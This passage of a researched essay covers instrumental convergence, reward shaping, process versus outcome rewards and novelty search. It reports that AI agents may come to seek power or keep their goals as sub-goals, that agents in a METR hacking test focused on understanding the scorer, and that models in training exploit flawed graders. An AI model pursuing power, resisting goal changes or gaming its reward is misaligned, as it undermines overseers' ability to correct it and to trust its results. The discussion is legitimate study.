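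Gallow's conclusions get closer to Bostrom's when one choice leads to another. Suppose Sia can take today's prize or wait for tomorrow's, and taking a prize ends the game. If there are five prizes and she is equally likely to like any of them best, she should wait on the first day in four cases out of five, which matches the Pac-Man result.

For much the same reason, Sia is biased towards keeping her desires. Suppose she will choose between *a* and *b* tomorrow, but could change her desires today so that she would choose *a*. If she keeps her desires, she gets the better of two outcomes, *a* with her old desires or *b* with her old desires. If she changes them, she gets only one, *a* with new desires. When all three outcomes are equally likely to be her favourite, she keeps her desires two times in three. Gallow accepts this as the most plausible item on Bostrom's list.

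He doesn't accept that survival follows as a sub-goal. Suppose Sia can either take a safe option, which ends the game, or play a round of Russian roulette with a one-in-six chance of death. If she survives, she gets the same choice again. More of her possible plans begin with playing than with the safe option, so random desires will usually favour playing, other things being equal. A bias towards having more choices later can therefore endanger her life.

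Gallow's assumption that Sia values each outcome independently is open to question, because under real goals similar outcomes have similar value. A robot that wants parcels on shelves will care about a delivery on Tuesday about as much as one on Monday, whatever colour the walls are. More batteries and more time help with goals like that, while for Sia they might lead to an outcome she hates for no particular reason. Her indifference between two acts may reflect how Gallow picked her desires more than how any machine that engineers would build would choose. The same objection applies to shuffling rewards in Turner's proofs. In an online discussion, a reader told Gallow that the vast majority of random goals would favour gaining control early and using it later. He replied that he was not at all confident about what randomly sampled desires would favour in the decision under discussion.

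Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, defends part of the thesis. His agent moves through a finite tree of choices and chance events and tries to maximise the expected value of the final outcome. He lets it rank final outcomes in any way, whereas the earlier theorems assumed that it was adding up rewards over time. Tarsney concludes that power, on several definitions, is a convergent sub-goal. But he also proves that no such definition can rank every pair of options. For instance, whether a boat or a workshop gives an agent more power may depend on the agent's goal, and then the thesis makes no prediction. He thinks it predicts more when an agent has a good chance of gaining absolute or near-absolute power. That makes sense, because an agent that could bring about any outcome could bring about whichever outcome it ranks highest.

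Neither side has shown that a machine would pursue such sub-goals without restraint. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, points out that most people want money but few rob banks, even when they could get away with it, because they also care about other people and the law. Predicting a catastrophe would require showing that many agents would pursue power to the point of permanently disempowering humanity, and Thorstad doubts that existing arguments show this. In support, he asked the language model GPT-4o whether it would give everyone tumours to cure cancer faster, and it refused, giving sensible moral reasons.

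The answer shows that the model could recognise what was wrong with the plan, but it is weak evidence of what an AI agent would do during a long task, when nobody has asked it the question. Behaviour is better evidence, but harder to interpret. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in August 2026 that agents in a test of hacking skills seemed driven mainly by wanting to understand how the test's scorer worked. Understanding the scorer could be a convergent sub-goal, because it would help with almost any test, or the agents could have come to pursue it for its own sake.

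### What a sub-goal inherits

One way to tell a sub-goal from a final goal is to change the circumstances. Suppose two robots carry parcels through the far door every day. One wants the parcel on the shelf, and the other wants only to reach the far door:

| Change | Door as sub-goal | Door as final goal |
|---|---|---|
| Somebody locks the far door and leaves the near door open | uses the near door | still heads for the far door |
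| Somebody opens a quicker route through the window | uses the window | still heads for the far door |
| Somebody moves the shelf into the robot's own room | stays in the room | still heads for the far door |

Before any of these changes, the two robots look the same. Arbital's *Terminal versus instrumental goals / values / preferences* explains the difference in terms of where the value lies. An event can have final value whatever happens afterwards, while its value as a means depends on what it is likely to lead to. Adding the two kinds together may count the same benefit twice, once for reaching the door and again for the delivery. (Designers who give a robot separate points for sub-goals face a related difficulty.)

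John Wentworth and David Lorell (2025) argue in *Instrumental Goals Are A Different And Friendlier Kind Of Thing* that the difference between sub-goals and final goals matters for safety. They imagine a cook whose only goal is to bake one chocolate cake. The cook doesn't mind if the oven melts ten minutes after the cake is done. But the cook has no cocoa powder, so getting some becomes a sub-goal. A melted oven or broken eggs would be a disaster while the cook is out buying cocoa. The sub-goal therefore carries limits that the final goal lacks, because the cook must get the cocoa without spoiling anything else the cake needs.

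The block planner went wrong when it ignored such limits and put A on B without accounting for where B had to go. Wentworth and Lorell extend these limits to several agents with a second example, a restaurant where every chef wants the business to succeed. A chef who uses some of the eggs should put the rest where the others will look for them. Nobody knows what the next customer will order, so it also makes sense to leave plenty of clean plates and counter space. A chef who cared only about one cake might grab all the plates, but a chef baking it for the restaurant has reason to keep them available. On this view, convergent sub-goals can make agents more considerate.

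But the limits protect only what the final goal needs. If the parcel robot has only one delivery to make, it has no reason to spare the vase on its way to the window, though it would if the vase were tomorrow's parcel. A designer who left the vase out of the goal cannot count on the sub-goals to protect it. A commenter on *Instrumental Goals Are A Different And Friendlier Kind Of Thing* made the similar point that the chefs' limits do little to keep the restaurant kitchen liveable for cockroaches.

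Max Harms, who wrote the main objection to the post, noted that the other chefs are all working towards the same goals. Two agents who knew they shared goals would want to coordinate anyway, so the example doesn't show that an agent would be considerate towards anyone whose goals differ from its own. Another commenter pointed out that a bomb meant for an enemy also destroys whatever else is nearby, and that an agent facing opposition has reasons to hide its plans and hoard resources.

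Wentworth and Lorell go further and suggest building an AI with no final goal at all. All its goals would be like sub-goals, and it would respect the limits that many different goals have in common. They hope it would be corrigible, meaning roughly that it would let people correct it or switch it off. The proposal contradicts Aristotle's argument that a chain of goals has to end. One commenter suggested that the chain could form a circle, as in a video game where players kill monsters to gain experience and gain experience to get better at killing monsters. The commenter thought that, for people, even this circle rests on a basic desire for achievement.

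A more practical difficulty is that limits sometimes need to be broken. A restaurant may have to close for renovation, which stops the chefs from cooking for a while but helps the business in the long run. Somebody has to check a closure against the final goal to tell whether it is worthwhile. Harms distinguished this check from a rule that permits only small, local and reversible changes. An agent could follow such a rule without having a final goal, but he suspected that these rules are usually either brittle or crippling. Wentworth and Lorell present their proposal as a direction for research, without a working system or proof.

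Their claim about inherited limits also assumes that an agent pursues a sub-goal only while it serves the larger goal. This is usually true of explicit plans. *Terminal Values and Instrumental Values* observes that people don't usually drive to the supermarket for chocolate if they know the chocolate is gone. But John Stuart Mill pointed out in *Utilitarianism* that people first want money for what it can buy and often come to want it for itself. Harms also mentioned money and agreed with the post that a process serving a larger goal tends to need to be corrigible. Pursuing money is fine until it interferes with the ends it was supposed to serve, so whatever pursues the final goal must be able to change or stop the pursuit of the sub-goal.

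A machine can also pursue a sub-goal when it no longer serves the goal. Thorstad describes an experiment by Langosco di Langosco and colleagues in which an agent learned to open chests with keys. The agent came to pursue keys as well as chests, and where keys were plentiful, it collected them and ignored the chests. Training had apparently made collecting keys a goal in itself, whereas a planner whose goal was to open chests would have stopped once it had enough keys. Thorstad thinks that a system trained on text from nearly every area of human knowledge is much less likely to make this mistake. That may be true of keys and chests, where any language model can explain the error, but explaining an error when asked is easier than avoiding it in unfamiliar work.

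## Does prescribing the steps limit the result?

Suppose the parcel robot's designer replaces the single goal of delivery with two instructions: leave the room by the nearest door, then take the parcel to the shelf. The robot takes the near door, which is 3 steps away, and reaches the shelf after 15 steps. The far door is 5 steps away, but that route would have taken only 11 steps in total. The robot carried out both instructions perfectly, so the 4 extra steps come from how the designer divided the task.

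### Solving the parts and solving the whole

Thomas Dietterich analysed this problem in *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with the MAXQ Value Function Decomposition*. In his method, a programmer divides a task into a hierarchy of subtasks, and the system learns a strategy for each one. The hierarchy restricts the system in two ways. It can forbid certain actions during a subtask, for example by preventing a taxi from picking up a passenger while it is navigating. Once the system starts a subtask, it must also continue until it reaches one of the end points the programmer chose.

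Dietterich distinguishes two standards that a system can meet within these restrictions. A strategy is *hierarchically optimal* if no other strategy that fits the hierarchy scores better. It is *recursively optimal* if the system solves each subtask as well as possible on its own, taking the solutions of any smaller subtasks inside it as given and ignoring what comes afterwards. For the parcel robot, with the window open but the instructions requiring a door:

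| Standard | Route | Steps |
|---|---|---|
| Best of all strategies | window | 6 |
| Hierarchically optimal | far door | 11 |
| Recursively optimal | near door | 15 |

Ruling out the window adds 5 steps. Solving the two subtasks separately adds another 4, although the 11-step route was available. More training won't remove these extra steps.

Engineers accept recursive optimality because it lets them reuse solutions. A robot that has learned the quickest way out of a room can use that route whether it is going to the shelf, the charger or the street. If the best exit depends on the destination, the robot has to learn more than one way out.

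One fix is to give each exit a score. If the subtask of leaving the room ends with −12 points at the near door and −6 at the far door, the totals are −15 and −11, so the robot picks the far door. But these scores are the distances from each door to the shelf, so the designer must already know those distances. Dietterich describes an algorithm by Dean and Lin that starts with guesses and corrects them by solving the whole problem repeatedly, but this isn't always faster than ignoring the hierarchy. *A Tutorial on Bayesian Optimization of Expensive Cost Functions* (2010) mentions another fix, which is to include the relevant information in the subtask, so that the robot learns to leave the room *on the way to the shelf*.

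Badly chosen steps can also prevent the robot from finishing. Dietterich gives an example in which the subtask for the second room ends when the robot reaches the goal or leaves the room, which seems natural because the subtask for the first room also ends when the robot leaves. From most places in the second room, a door is nearer than the goal, so the robot walks back out. The first subtask then sends it in again, and the cycle repeats forever.

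A designer can avoid these losses by offering ready-made steps without requiring them. Dietterich cites a proof by Sutton, Precup and Singh that their learning method converges to the best strategy overall if the system can still use all its basic actions. The proof doesn't cover how long that takes, and the ready-made steps may slow learning.

### Paying for progress

A designer can reward the steps instead of dictating them. In this approach, called reward shaping, the designer adds rewards for progress to the reward for the task itself, usually because a learner rewarded only at the end would take too long to discover what works.

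In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, Randløv and Alstrøm trained a simulated cyclist to balance and ride to a goal. In their first experiments, they rewarded it for riding towards the goal but didn't penalise it for riding away. It rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point.

In *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, a lecture on reward shaping, Klassen (2016) uses a numerical example to show how rewarding steps toward a goal can favor going back and forth over reaching it. Each move loses 1 point, reaching the goal gains 100, and the designer adds 3 points for every move in the right direction. Moving forward and then back gains 3 points and loses 2, for a net gain of 1 point. An agent that repeats this for long enough will outscore one that goes to the goal.

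The obvious cure is to deduct 3 points for every move in the wrong direction. The round trip then costs 2 points, exactly as it did before the designer added anything. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, proved a general version of this. Let Φ (the Greek letter phi) be any function that assigns a number, called a potential, to each situation. Whenever the system moves from situation s to situation s′, the designer adds

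γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

to its reward, where γ is the discount factor. Consider a path of three moves, from s₀ through s₁ and s₂ to s₃. After discounting, the additions are:

- first move: γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)
- second move: γ²Φ(s₂) − γΦ(s₁)
- third move: γ³Φ(s₃) − γ²Φ(s₂)

The potentials of s₁ and s₂ each appear once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so they cancel. Mathematicians call such a sum telescoping. Only γ³Φ(s₃) − Φ(s₀) is left, and the same cancellation works for a path of any length T:

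shaped total = original total + γᵀΦ(last situation) − Φ(first situation)

*Calculus on MDPs* (2022) explains that the term for the last situation disappears if the path goes on forever, γ is less than 1 and the potentials stay within some bound. If the task ends, the designer can remove that term by giving the final situation a potential of zero. The remaining term depends only on where the system starts, which its strategy cannot affect. Every strategy's average total therefore changes by the same amount, and the ranking of strategies stays the same.

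This protects the designer even from bad advice. Suppose the parcel robot's designer believes, wrongly, that the near door is best, and wants to encourage the robot to use it. The designer could add a one-off bonus of 10 points for reaching that door. Or the designer could give the door a potential of 10 and everywhere else a potential of 0, which without discounting adds 10 points when the robot arrives at the door and takes them away when it moves on:

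| Route | Steps only | With a 10-point bonus | With a potential of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near door | −15 | −5 | −15 |
| Far door | −11 | −11 | −11 |
| Window | −6 | −6 | −6 |

The bonus makes the worst route the best one. The potential doesn't change which route is best, though it may lead the robot to try the near door earlier. Ng and colleagues also proved that, apart from rescaling the original reward, any other kind of addition can make the wrong strategy optimal in some environment, so a designer who uses one has to know more about the environment to be safe.

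Although the potential has no effect on the best strategy, it helps by giving the system information earlier. Klassen points out that the ideal potential would be the best score obtainable from each situation. The system could then tell a good move from a bad one without waiting to see how things turned out. A designer who knew those scores would hardly need the system, but rough guesses can work too. For a robot crossing a grid, Ng and colleagues used an estimate based on the distance to the goal. When the robot had to collect four flags in order, they used a potential that rose with each flag. They report that such potentials can greatly reduce learning time.

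Many learning algorithms keep an estimate of how good each action is and correct it with experience. In *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, Wiewiora proved that a learner whose initial estimates come from the potential makes the same updates throughout as one that receives the shaping rewards. This kind of shaping therefore works like a set of initial estimates. Experience can correct wrong estimates, but that takes time, and the theorem doesn't guarantee that a learner that stops early will have corrected them.

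Many designers still use rewards without this guarantee. In systems such as Eureka and Text2Reward, a language model writes the reward function. *Policy-Invariant Reward Shaping from LLM Feedback* (2026) warns that the theorem doesn't cover these systems, so a bad suggestion from the model can change which strategy is best. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) adds that a bonus for every step is riskier than a single bonus for a milestone, because it can reward the system for taking longer. The classic guarantee also assumes that the potential stays fixed. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026) surveys systems whose guidance changes during training, and considers how quickly it can change without destabilizing learning an open question.

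### When a different reward serves the goal better

Ng and colleagues wanted to help a learner without changing which strategy is best. But a learner with little time or foresight may never find that strategy, and then it could do better by maximising something other than its original goal.

*Where Do Rewards Come From?* (Singh, Lewis and Barto, 2009) treats the choice of reward function as a search problem. A fitness function scores the agent's whole life, and a separate reward function drives its learning. The optimal reward function is the one that gives the agent the highest average fitness across the environments it might face. The approach is modeled on evolution, which selects for reproduction but has produced animals that enjoy eating and playing.

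In one experiment, Singh and colleagues tested 3,240 reward functions on an agent in a six-by-six grid, each over a lifetime of 75,000 steps. The agent gained fitness only by eating, but it couldn't eat while thirsty. Every reward function that beat the best one based on hunger alone also penalised thirst, although drinking added nothing to fitness directly. The penalty had to be small, because agents penalised too heavily for thirst drank so much that they didn't eat enough.

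An agent that learned perfectly could have worked out the value of water from the food reward, since drinking was a necessary sub-goal. But rewarding drinking directly worked better for the actual agent.

Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010), in *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, tested the idea on agents with specific handicaps. In one experiment, a simulated bird looked for worms in three dead-end corridors. One corridor had a worm at its end, and whenever the bird ate it, a new worm appeared at the end of one of the other two. The designer wanted the bird to eat as many worms as possible, but the bird could see a worm only when it was on the same square, and it could not remember which corridors it had just searched.

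Sorg and colleagues then looked for a better reward by combining two ingredients. One was a reward for eating. The other was a reward for novelty, which was larger the longer it had been since the bird last took the same action in the same place. They ran each agent for 200,000 steps and averaged the results over 200 trials:

| Agent | Worms per step | Steps per worm (approx.) |
|---|---|---|
| Rewarded only for eating | 0.0000086 | 116,000 |
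| Moving at random | 0.0060 | 167 |
| Rewarded for eating and novelty | 0.0745 | 13 |
| Able to remember where it had looked | 0.1153 | 9 |

The bird whose reward was exactly the designer's goal did far worse than one that moved at random. The best reward put almost seven times as much weight on novelty as on eating, and with it the bird scored about 65% as much as the agent with a memory. A potential that changed only early learning wouldn't have been enough, because the worms kept moving, so the bird had to keep exploring for its whole life.

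This result is striking, but Sorg and colleagues designed the corridors to expose the handicap and included novelty because they expected it to help. They also picked the winning reward by counting worms in simulations, so the designer's goal still determined which reward was best, even though the bird never had to maximise that goal. In another pair of environments, where the obstacles were a dark room and a strong wind, a single reward with rounded weights came close to the best possible score in both. This suggests that such rewards needn't be tuned to one environment, though two small grids are limited evidence.

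The advantage also depends on how limited the agent is. In an earlier version of the experiment, the bird could see the worm but could plan only a limited number of moves ahead. A better reward sometimes helped the bird as much as planning two more moves ahead. But once the bird could plan eight moves ahead, which was enough to reach a worm from anywhere, no other reward did better than the designer's own. Sorg and colleagues conjecture that this holds in general, and that a different reward helps less as agents become less limited.

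### The Bitter Lesson

Richard Sutton, who proposed the reward hypothesis, made a similar claim about the history of AI in his essay *The Bitter Lesson* (2019). He argued that general methods that use more computing power have far outperformed methods that rely on human knowledge. In his examples of chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision, researchers built in what they knew about the problem, which helped at first and was satisfying to do. In the long run, he wrote, progress from this approach levelled off, and simpler systems based on search and learning overtook it as computers became cheaper.

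In chess, for example, the methods that defeated world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive search, which disappointed researchers who had tried to give computers a human understanding of the game. In a later example, AlphaGo Zero learned Go without human games. Sutton concluded that researchers should build systems that can discover things for themselves rather than build in what people have already discovered.

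The roboticist Rodney Brooks replied to Sutton's essay within days in *A Better Lesson* (2019). He pointed out that people had designed the convolutional networks behind the recent successes in vision. These networks apply the same small filters all over an image, so they don't have to learn separately to recognize a cat in the left corner and a cat in the right corner. Brooks thought that human ingenuity had moved to a different part of the system, and that learning everything from scratch wasted data, computing power and electricity. Sutton mentions convolution in his essay but treats it as a minimal assumption. The two disagree partly about how much a designer can build in before it counts as human knowledge.

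The machine-learning researcher Max Welling raised another objection in *Do we still need models or just more data and compute?* (2019). He argued that a system needs little help from people when data are plentiful, but that human knowledge has to fill the gaps when data are scarce. A Go program can generate as many practice games as needed because the rules are known exactly, but a self-driving car can't generate data for every rare event on the road.

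Welling's objection fits the experiments with the bird, where extra guidance helped a limited learner but not one that could plan far enough. So Sutton may be right about fields where computing power and data keep growing, but wrong about an engineer who has a small robot and a deadline. Another weakness in his evidence is that general methods eventually won in all four of his fields, and he doesn't systematically count the fields where they didn't. His lesson also doesn't apply to goals in the same way, because the chess programs that searched for their own moves still got the definition of winning from people.

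### Marking the steps or marking the answer

Language models have made the argument about prescribed steps more practical. A model usually writes out its reasoning before answering a mathematics problem. Its trainers can reward it for a correct final answer (an outcome reward) or for each good step in the reasoning (a process reward).

A process reward shows where a solution went wrong, and it doesn't reward a model for reaching the right answer by luck. *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023) made the best-known early case for it. Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI collected about 800,000 human judgements of individual steps in solutions written by a language model. They used the judgements to train a second model to grade reasoning, and compared it with a model trained only on whether final answers were correct. Each grader picked the best of 1,860 attempted solutions to each of 500 test problems.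 The grader trained on steps picked a correct solution for 78.2% of the problems, and the grader trained on final answers did so for 72.4%. Choosing the most common answer was correct for 69.6%.

The two markers were trained on different sets of solutions, so the comparison wasn't perfectly controlled, but marking the steps also did better in a smaller experiment that removed this difference. A bigger limitation is that the markers were only used to choose among finished solutions. Lightman and colleagues didn't use them to train the model that wrote the solutions, so they didn't test whether rewarding human ideas of a good step would narrow what a model learns to do.

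In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek published *DeepSeek-R1*, which describes training a model called R1-Zero with rewards only for correct answers and for a simple format that separated the reasoning from the answer. The researchers skipped the usual stage of showing the model worked examples before reinforcement learning, because they hypothesized that reasoning patterns defined by humans might limit what the model explored. They also decided against process rewards, which score individual reasoning steps, because it is hard to define a single step, hard to tell whether an intermediate step is right, and easy for a model in training to exploit flaws in a learned grading model.

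On the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a competition for strong school students, R1-Zero's average score rose from 15.6% before this training to 77.9% after it. Taking the most common of many answers to each problem raised the score to 86.7%. R1-Zero also began to write much longer solutions, check its work and try other approaches. Nobody had rewarded these sub-goals directly, but they led to more correct answers.

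But without human examples, R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English and Chinese, neither of which affected its reward. To make R1, the final model, the researchers added thousands of examples of readable reasoning, a reward for sticking to one language, and further training for tasks such as writing, where no simple rule can check the answer. The language reward slightly lowered the model's performance. An intermediate version trained on the readable examples followed instructions much better than R1-Zero but did worse on AIME. The researchers attributed this to the small number of examples. Further training made up the loss, and R1 scored 79.8% on AIME.

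The human patterns had therefore supplied qualities that people wanted and the outcome reward left out. It is less clear that they limited the reasoning. R1 scored slightly higher than R1-Zero on the AIME, but the exam has only 30 problems a year, so small differences mean little. R1-Zero also drew on human reasoning, because it started from a model that had learned from an enormous amount of human writing, including mathematics. The experiment shows that a model with this background can improve a great deal without anyone marking its steps, but it doesn't show that marking them would have held the model back.

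Researchers are still trying to get the benefits of both. *SHAPE* (2026) argues that a reward for the final answer alone is too sparse and can encourage overthinking. It gives each stage of a solution a potential, like the one for the flags, that rises as the reasoning gets closer to an answer. It also discounts long solutions to discourage padding. Ng and colleagues' theorem assumes a fixed discount factor, so it doesn't automatically apply to a discount that depends on length.

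*Characterizing, Evaluating, and Optimizing Complex Reasoning* (2026) uses a model's rating of the quality of the reasoning as the potential. The question on its own has a rating of zero, and the intermediate ratings cancel when the additions are summed, so only the rating of the complete response is left. The trainers therefore don't have to rate every intermediate sentence. But the total now depends on that final rating, so of two correct responses, the one with the better rating earns more. If the rating could outweigh the reward for a correct answer, a wrong answer with highly rated reasoning could earn more than a correct one.

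*TACO* (2026) applies the idea to models that use tools, such as a search engine. It checks what the model would answer before and after using the tool, and rewards the change in correctness. A search earns credit if it turns a wrong answer into a right one, and loses credit if it does the opposite, so nobody has to decide in advance when a good solution would use a search engine. The reward is again a difference of potentials, but *TACO* claims no complete guarantee, because the check is approximate and training adjusts the rewards across groups of attempts.

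## Can aiming at a goal prevent reaching it?

Suppose the parcel robot's designer doesn't specify any steps and scores the robot only by how close the parcel is to the shelf when time runs out. The shelf stands just behind the wall between the two rooms, so a robot that carries the parcel straight to the wall gets a good score. Going from there to either door would take the parcel further from the shelf. An optimiser that makes small changes and keeps only those that raise the score will leave the robot at the wall.

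The designer's score ranks the outcomes correctly, since a parcel on the shelf still scores higher than one at the wall, but it is a poor guide on the way to the shelf. Researchers call an objective deceptive when its score rises on the way to a dead end. Lehman and Stanley (2011), in *Abandoning Objectives*, compare the problem to a Chinese finger trap. To get free, you have to push your fingers together first, even though pulling them apart seems the obvious way out. Pushing them together is a stepping stone, an intermediate result that makes a later one reachable, whether or not the two look alike.

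Whether an objective is deceptive also depends on the optimiser. A program that tried each complete route once would not get stuck at the wall, because it would compare finished deliveries. Lehman and Stanley therefore call a problem deceptive if a reasonable evolutionary algorithm won't reach the goal in a reasonable time, and usually the only way to find out is to run the algorithm. They suggest as a rule of thumb that ambitious goals are more deceptive, because the designer knows less about the steps that lead to them. The theorem about shaping rewards doesn't rule out deception, because it concerns which strategy is best, not whether a search will find it.

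### Searching for something new

An evolutionary algorithm keeps a population of strategies, copies the high scorers with random changes, and repeats. The score, or fitness, usually measures progress towards the goal. Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley, then at the University of Central Florida, replaced it with a measure of how unusual each strategy's behaviour was. Their method, novelty search, works like this:

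1. Run each strategy and describe what it did in a few numbers, such as the position where a robot stopped.
2. Compare this behaviour with those of the current population and with an archive of earlier discoveries. Find the *k* most similar ones and average the distances to them.
3. If the average is above a threshold, add the behaviour to the archive.
4. Let the strategies with the highest averages reproduce, with random changes, and return to step 1.

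The novelty of a behaviour x is therefore

ρ(x) = (1/k) × [dist(x, μ₁) + … + dist(x, μₖ)]

where μ₁ to μₖ are its *k* nearest neighbours. Suppose *k* is 2 and earlier robots stopped 1, 2 and 3 metres along a corridor. A robot that stops at 2.5 metres is half a metre from each of its two nearest neighbours, so its novelty is 0.5. One that stops at 8 metres is 5 and 6 metres from its nearest neighbours and scores 5.5. Once several robots have stopped near 8 metres, stopping there earns little. The archive keeps the search from going back to places it has already explored. The program also checks whether any robot has reached the goal, but only so that it knows when to stop.

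Searching for new behaviour doesn't require trying every strategy, which would take far too long, because many strategies produce the same behaviour. Every way of getting stuck in the same corner, for example, counts as one. Lehman and Stanley also used an algorithm, NEAT, that starts with small neural networks and gradually adds to them, so simple behaviours tend to come first. Once the search has used up the simple ways of crashing, a robot can do something new only by steering around the walls.

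The experiments tested this on a simulated robot in two mazes, one harder than the other, with dead ends near the goal. One version of the search rewarded robots for stopping near the goal, another rewarded novelty, and a third assigned scores at random. A further experiment removed two outer walls from the harder maze and compared the first two versions again.

| Maze | Rewarding closeness to the goal | Rewarding novelty | Random scores |
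|---|---|---|---|
| Medium | 40 of 40 runs solved | 40 of 40 | 21 of 40 |
| Hard | 3 of 40 | 39 of 40 | 4 of 40 |
| Hard, two outer walls removed | 2 of 100 | 5 of 100 | not tested |

In the medium maze, goal-based search always succeeded, but it needed an average of 56,334 evaluations, compared with 18,274 for novelty search. In the hard maze, goal-based search did no better than random selection. Both searches used the same algorithm and differed only in how they scored candidates, so a weak algorithm alone can't explain the failure.

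However, Lehman and Stanley designed the hard maze to be deceptive, and novelty search worked there partly because the maze was closed. When two walls were removed, a robot could always end somewhere new by wandering into the empty space outside, without learning anything about mazes. Novelty search then succeeded in only 5 of 100 runs and goal-based search in 2, a difference that could easily be chance.

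A second experiment involved a two-legged robot that had 15 simulated seconds to walk as far as it could. Learning to walk has dead ends, even though nobody designed them. For example, a robot can score well at first by falling as far forward as possible, which doesn't lead to walking. Novelty search also rewarded falling over, but only in new ways, and after enough of those a robot had to stay upright to do anything new. Over 50 runs, the robots that novelty search produced walked 4.04 metres on average and 13.7 metres at best, while those rewarded for distance walked 2.88 metres on average and 6.8 metres at best.

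Lehman and Stanley warn against concluding that novelty search is better overall, because it does not reward improving a solution once it has found one. They suggest using an ordinary objective for that. They cite Jean-Baptiste Mouret's replication of the maze experiment, in which rewarding novelty alone found solutions fastest, while rewarding both novelty and closeness to the goal found more exact ones.

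### Is novelty just another objective?

An objective is any rule that scores behaviour, so novelty is one too. Lehman and Stanley describe a search with no objective *other than* finding new behaviours. Their experiments therefore show that the score guiding a search can differ from the test of its success, not that a search can do without an objective. The bird that caught more worms when rewarded mostly for novelty is another example. Novelty is unusual as an objective because a behaviour's score falls as other strategies repeat it, so a dead end doesn't keep a high score for long.

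The designer also has to choose how to describe behaviour. Recording where the robot stopped makes sense when the goal is a place. If the designer had recorded only the direction the robot was facing, the robot could have produced every behaviour the record could distinguish by turning round at the start.

Lehman and Stanley tried several descriptions in the hard maze:

- Recording 200 positions along the robot's path, instead of only the last, made no significant difference.
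- Dividing the maze into 16 squares, and treating all robots that stopped in the same square as identical, made the search about three times slower, but it still worked.
- Recording only the robot's distance from the goal reduced the successes to 11 of 40.

The last description did badly because it did not distinguish a robot in a dead end from one equally far from the goal but on the right path. The designer doesn't need to know the stepping stones in advance, but does need to understand the problem well enough to choose a description that separates them from dead ends. So in novelty search the designer still influences what the system finds, through the description instead of the goal.

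### Pictures that nobody was aiming for

Picbreeder was a website where people bred images. A user saw 15 images and picked the most appealing ones, and the program produced variations on them. Users could publish their favourites for others to continue from. Each image came from its own small neural network, which calculated each pixel's brightness or colour from its position. People found recognisable skulls, butterflies and cars this way, often from ancestors that looked like something else. The skull's ancestors included shapes like a crescent, a doughnut and a dish.

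In *On the Deleterious Effects of A Priori Objectives on Evolution and Representation* (2011), Woolley and Stanley tried to find six of these images on purpose. They used the same algorithm and the same kind of network, but replaced the users with a program that scored each image by its similarity to the target. They ran the search 20 times for each target, with each run lasting up to 30,000 generations of 150 images each.

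| Target | Generations on Picbreeder | Successful runs out of 20 | Average generations when successful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple pattern | 1 | 14 | 3,774 |
| Crescent | 12 | 11 | 3,500 |
| Eye | 12 | 1 | 4,840 |
| Warp | 5 | 0 | none |
| Butterfly | 90 | 0 | none |
| Skull | 74 | 0 | none |

Each failed attempt at the skull went through 4.5 million images. The line of descent that led to the original skull took 74 generations of 15 images each, or about 1,100 in total.

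The way the program measured similarity does not seem to explain its failures. When Woolley and Stanley gave it the right network structure for the simplest target, leaving only five connection weights to find, it succeeded in 19 of 20 runs. They think a more accurate measure would have made the harder images even harder to reach. The first seven or so generations that led to the eye look nothing like an eye, so a program with a more accurate measure would have been even more likely to reject them.

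Aiming at the target also led to more complex networks. The crescent's network had 7 connections on Picbreeder, but an average of 26 when the crescent was the target. Woolley and Stanley think this is because the program built the image piece by piece, adding a little structure whenever that made some part look more like the target.

The comparison is less fair than it looks, because its targets were chosen after people had found them. Reaching one particular image again is much harder than reaching some image in the first place. The 74 generations also count only the line that happened to lead to a skull. Other users were following lines that led elsewhere, and the site eventually collected almost 10,000 published images.

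Woolley and Stanley accept that Picbreeder found the skull only once, and say that a person trying to breed it again from scratch would find it virtually impossible. They reply that the site should get credit for consistently producing interesting images rather than for any one of them, just as nature gets credit for its variety though it never evolves the same species twice. This is a reasonable defence of Picbreeder, but it changes the claim. The experiment shows that resemblance to these targets was a bad guide to reaching them, but not that somebody who needs a picture of a skull would do better by not looking for one.

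### The same targets with a different optimiser

Fourteen years later, Stanley and Lehman helped test again whether a machine could reach the skull by aiming at it. In *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025) rearranged the skull's evolved network into regular layers without changing what it computed. They then replaced its weights with random ones and trained it by gradient descent to match the skull pixel by pixel. This method, which is used to train most modern AI, calculates how a slight change to each weight would affect the error, then adjusts all the weights together to reduce it.

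This worked, and the same procedure also worked for a butterfly and an apple. So making the skull a target doesn't by itself prevent a search from reaching it. The 2011 searches failed because they combined that target with a method that grew and changed networks at random. The structure of the network matters too, because gradient descent got stuck in all three attempts when Kumar and colleagues used the evolved network's original, irregular wiring.

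The 2011 finding about clumsy networks held up better. The skull is almost symmetrical, and in the Picbreeder network, symmetrical patterns appear in the early layers and persist. Changing a single weight can widen the mouth or make the skull wink. In the network trained by gradient descent, the two sides match only in the final picture, and changing a weight usually spoils the image in a meaningless way. Kumar and colleagues call the second network's structure a *fractured entangled representation*. It is fractured because the network computes one feature, such as the shape of an eye socket, in several unconnected places, and entangled because unrelated features affect one another.

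They think the order of discovery explains much of the difference. Picbreeder's users had found symmetry long before the skull appeared, and later images inherited it. Gradient descent optimized directly for the target image, and its objective did not favor one shared rule for both sides over two separate drawings that matched.

*Unified Factored Representations Resist Catastrophic Forgetting*, a later paper on the same subject, adds that Picbreeder favours networks in which small changes produce varied images that people like. This may not matter to someone who wants only this skull, but the Picbreeder network might be more useful for going on to other faces. So a search aimed at one goal could reach it and still leave a poor starting point for the next.

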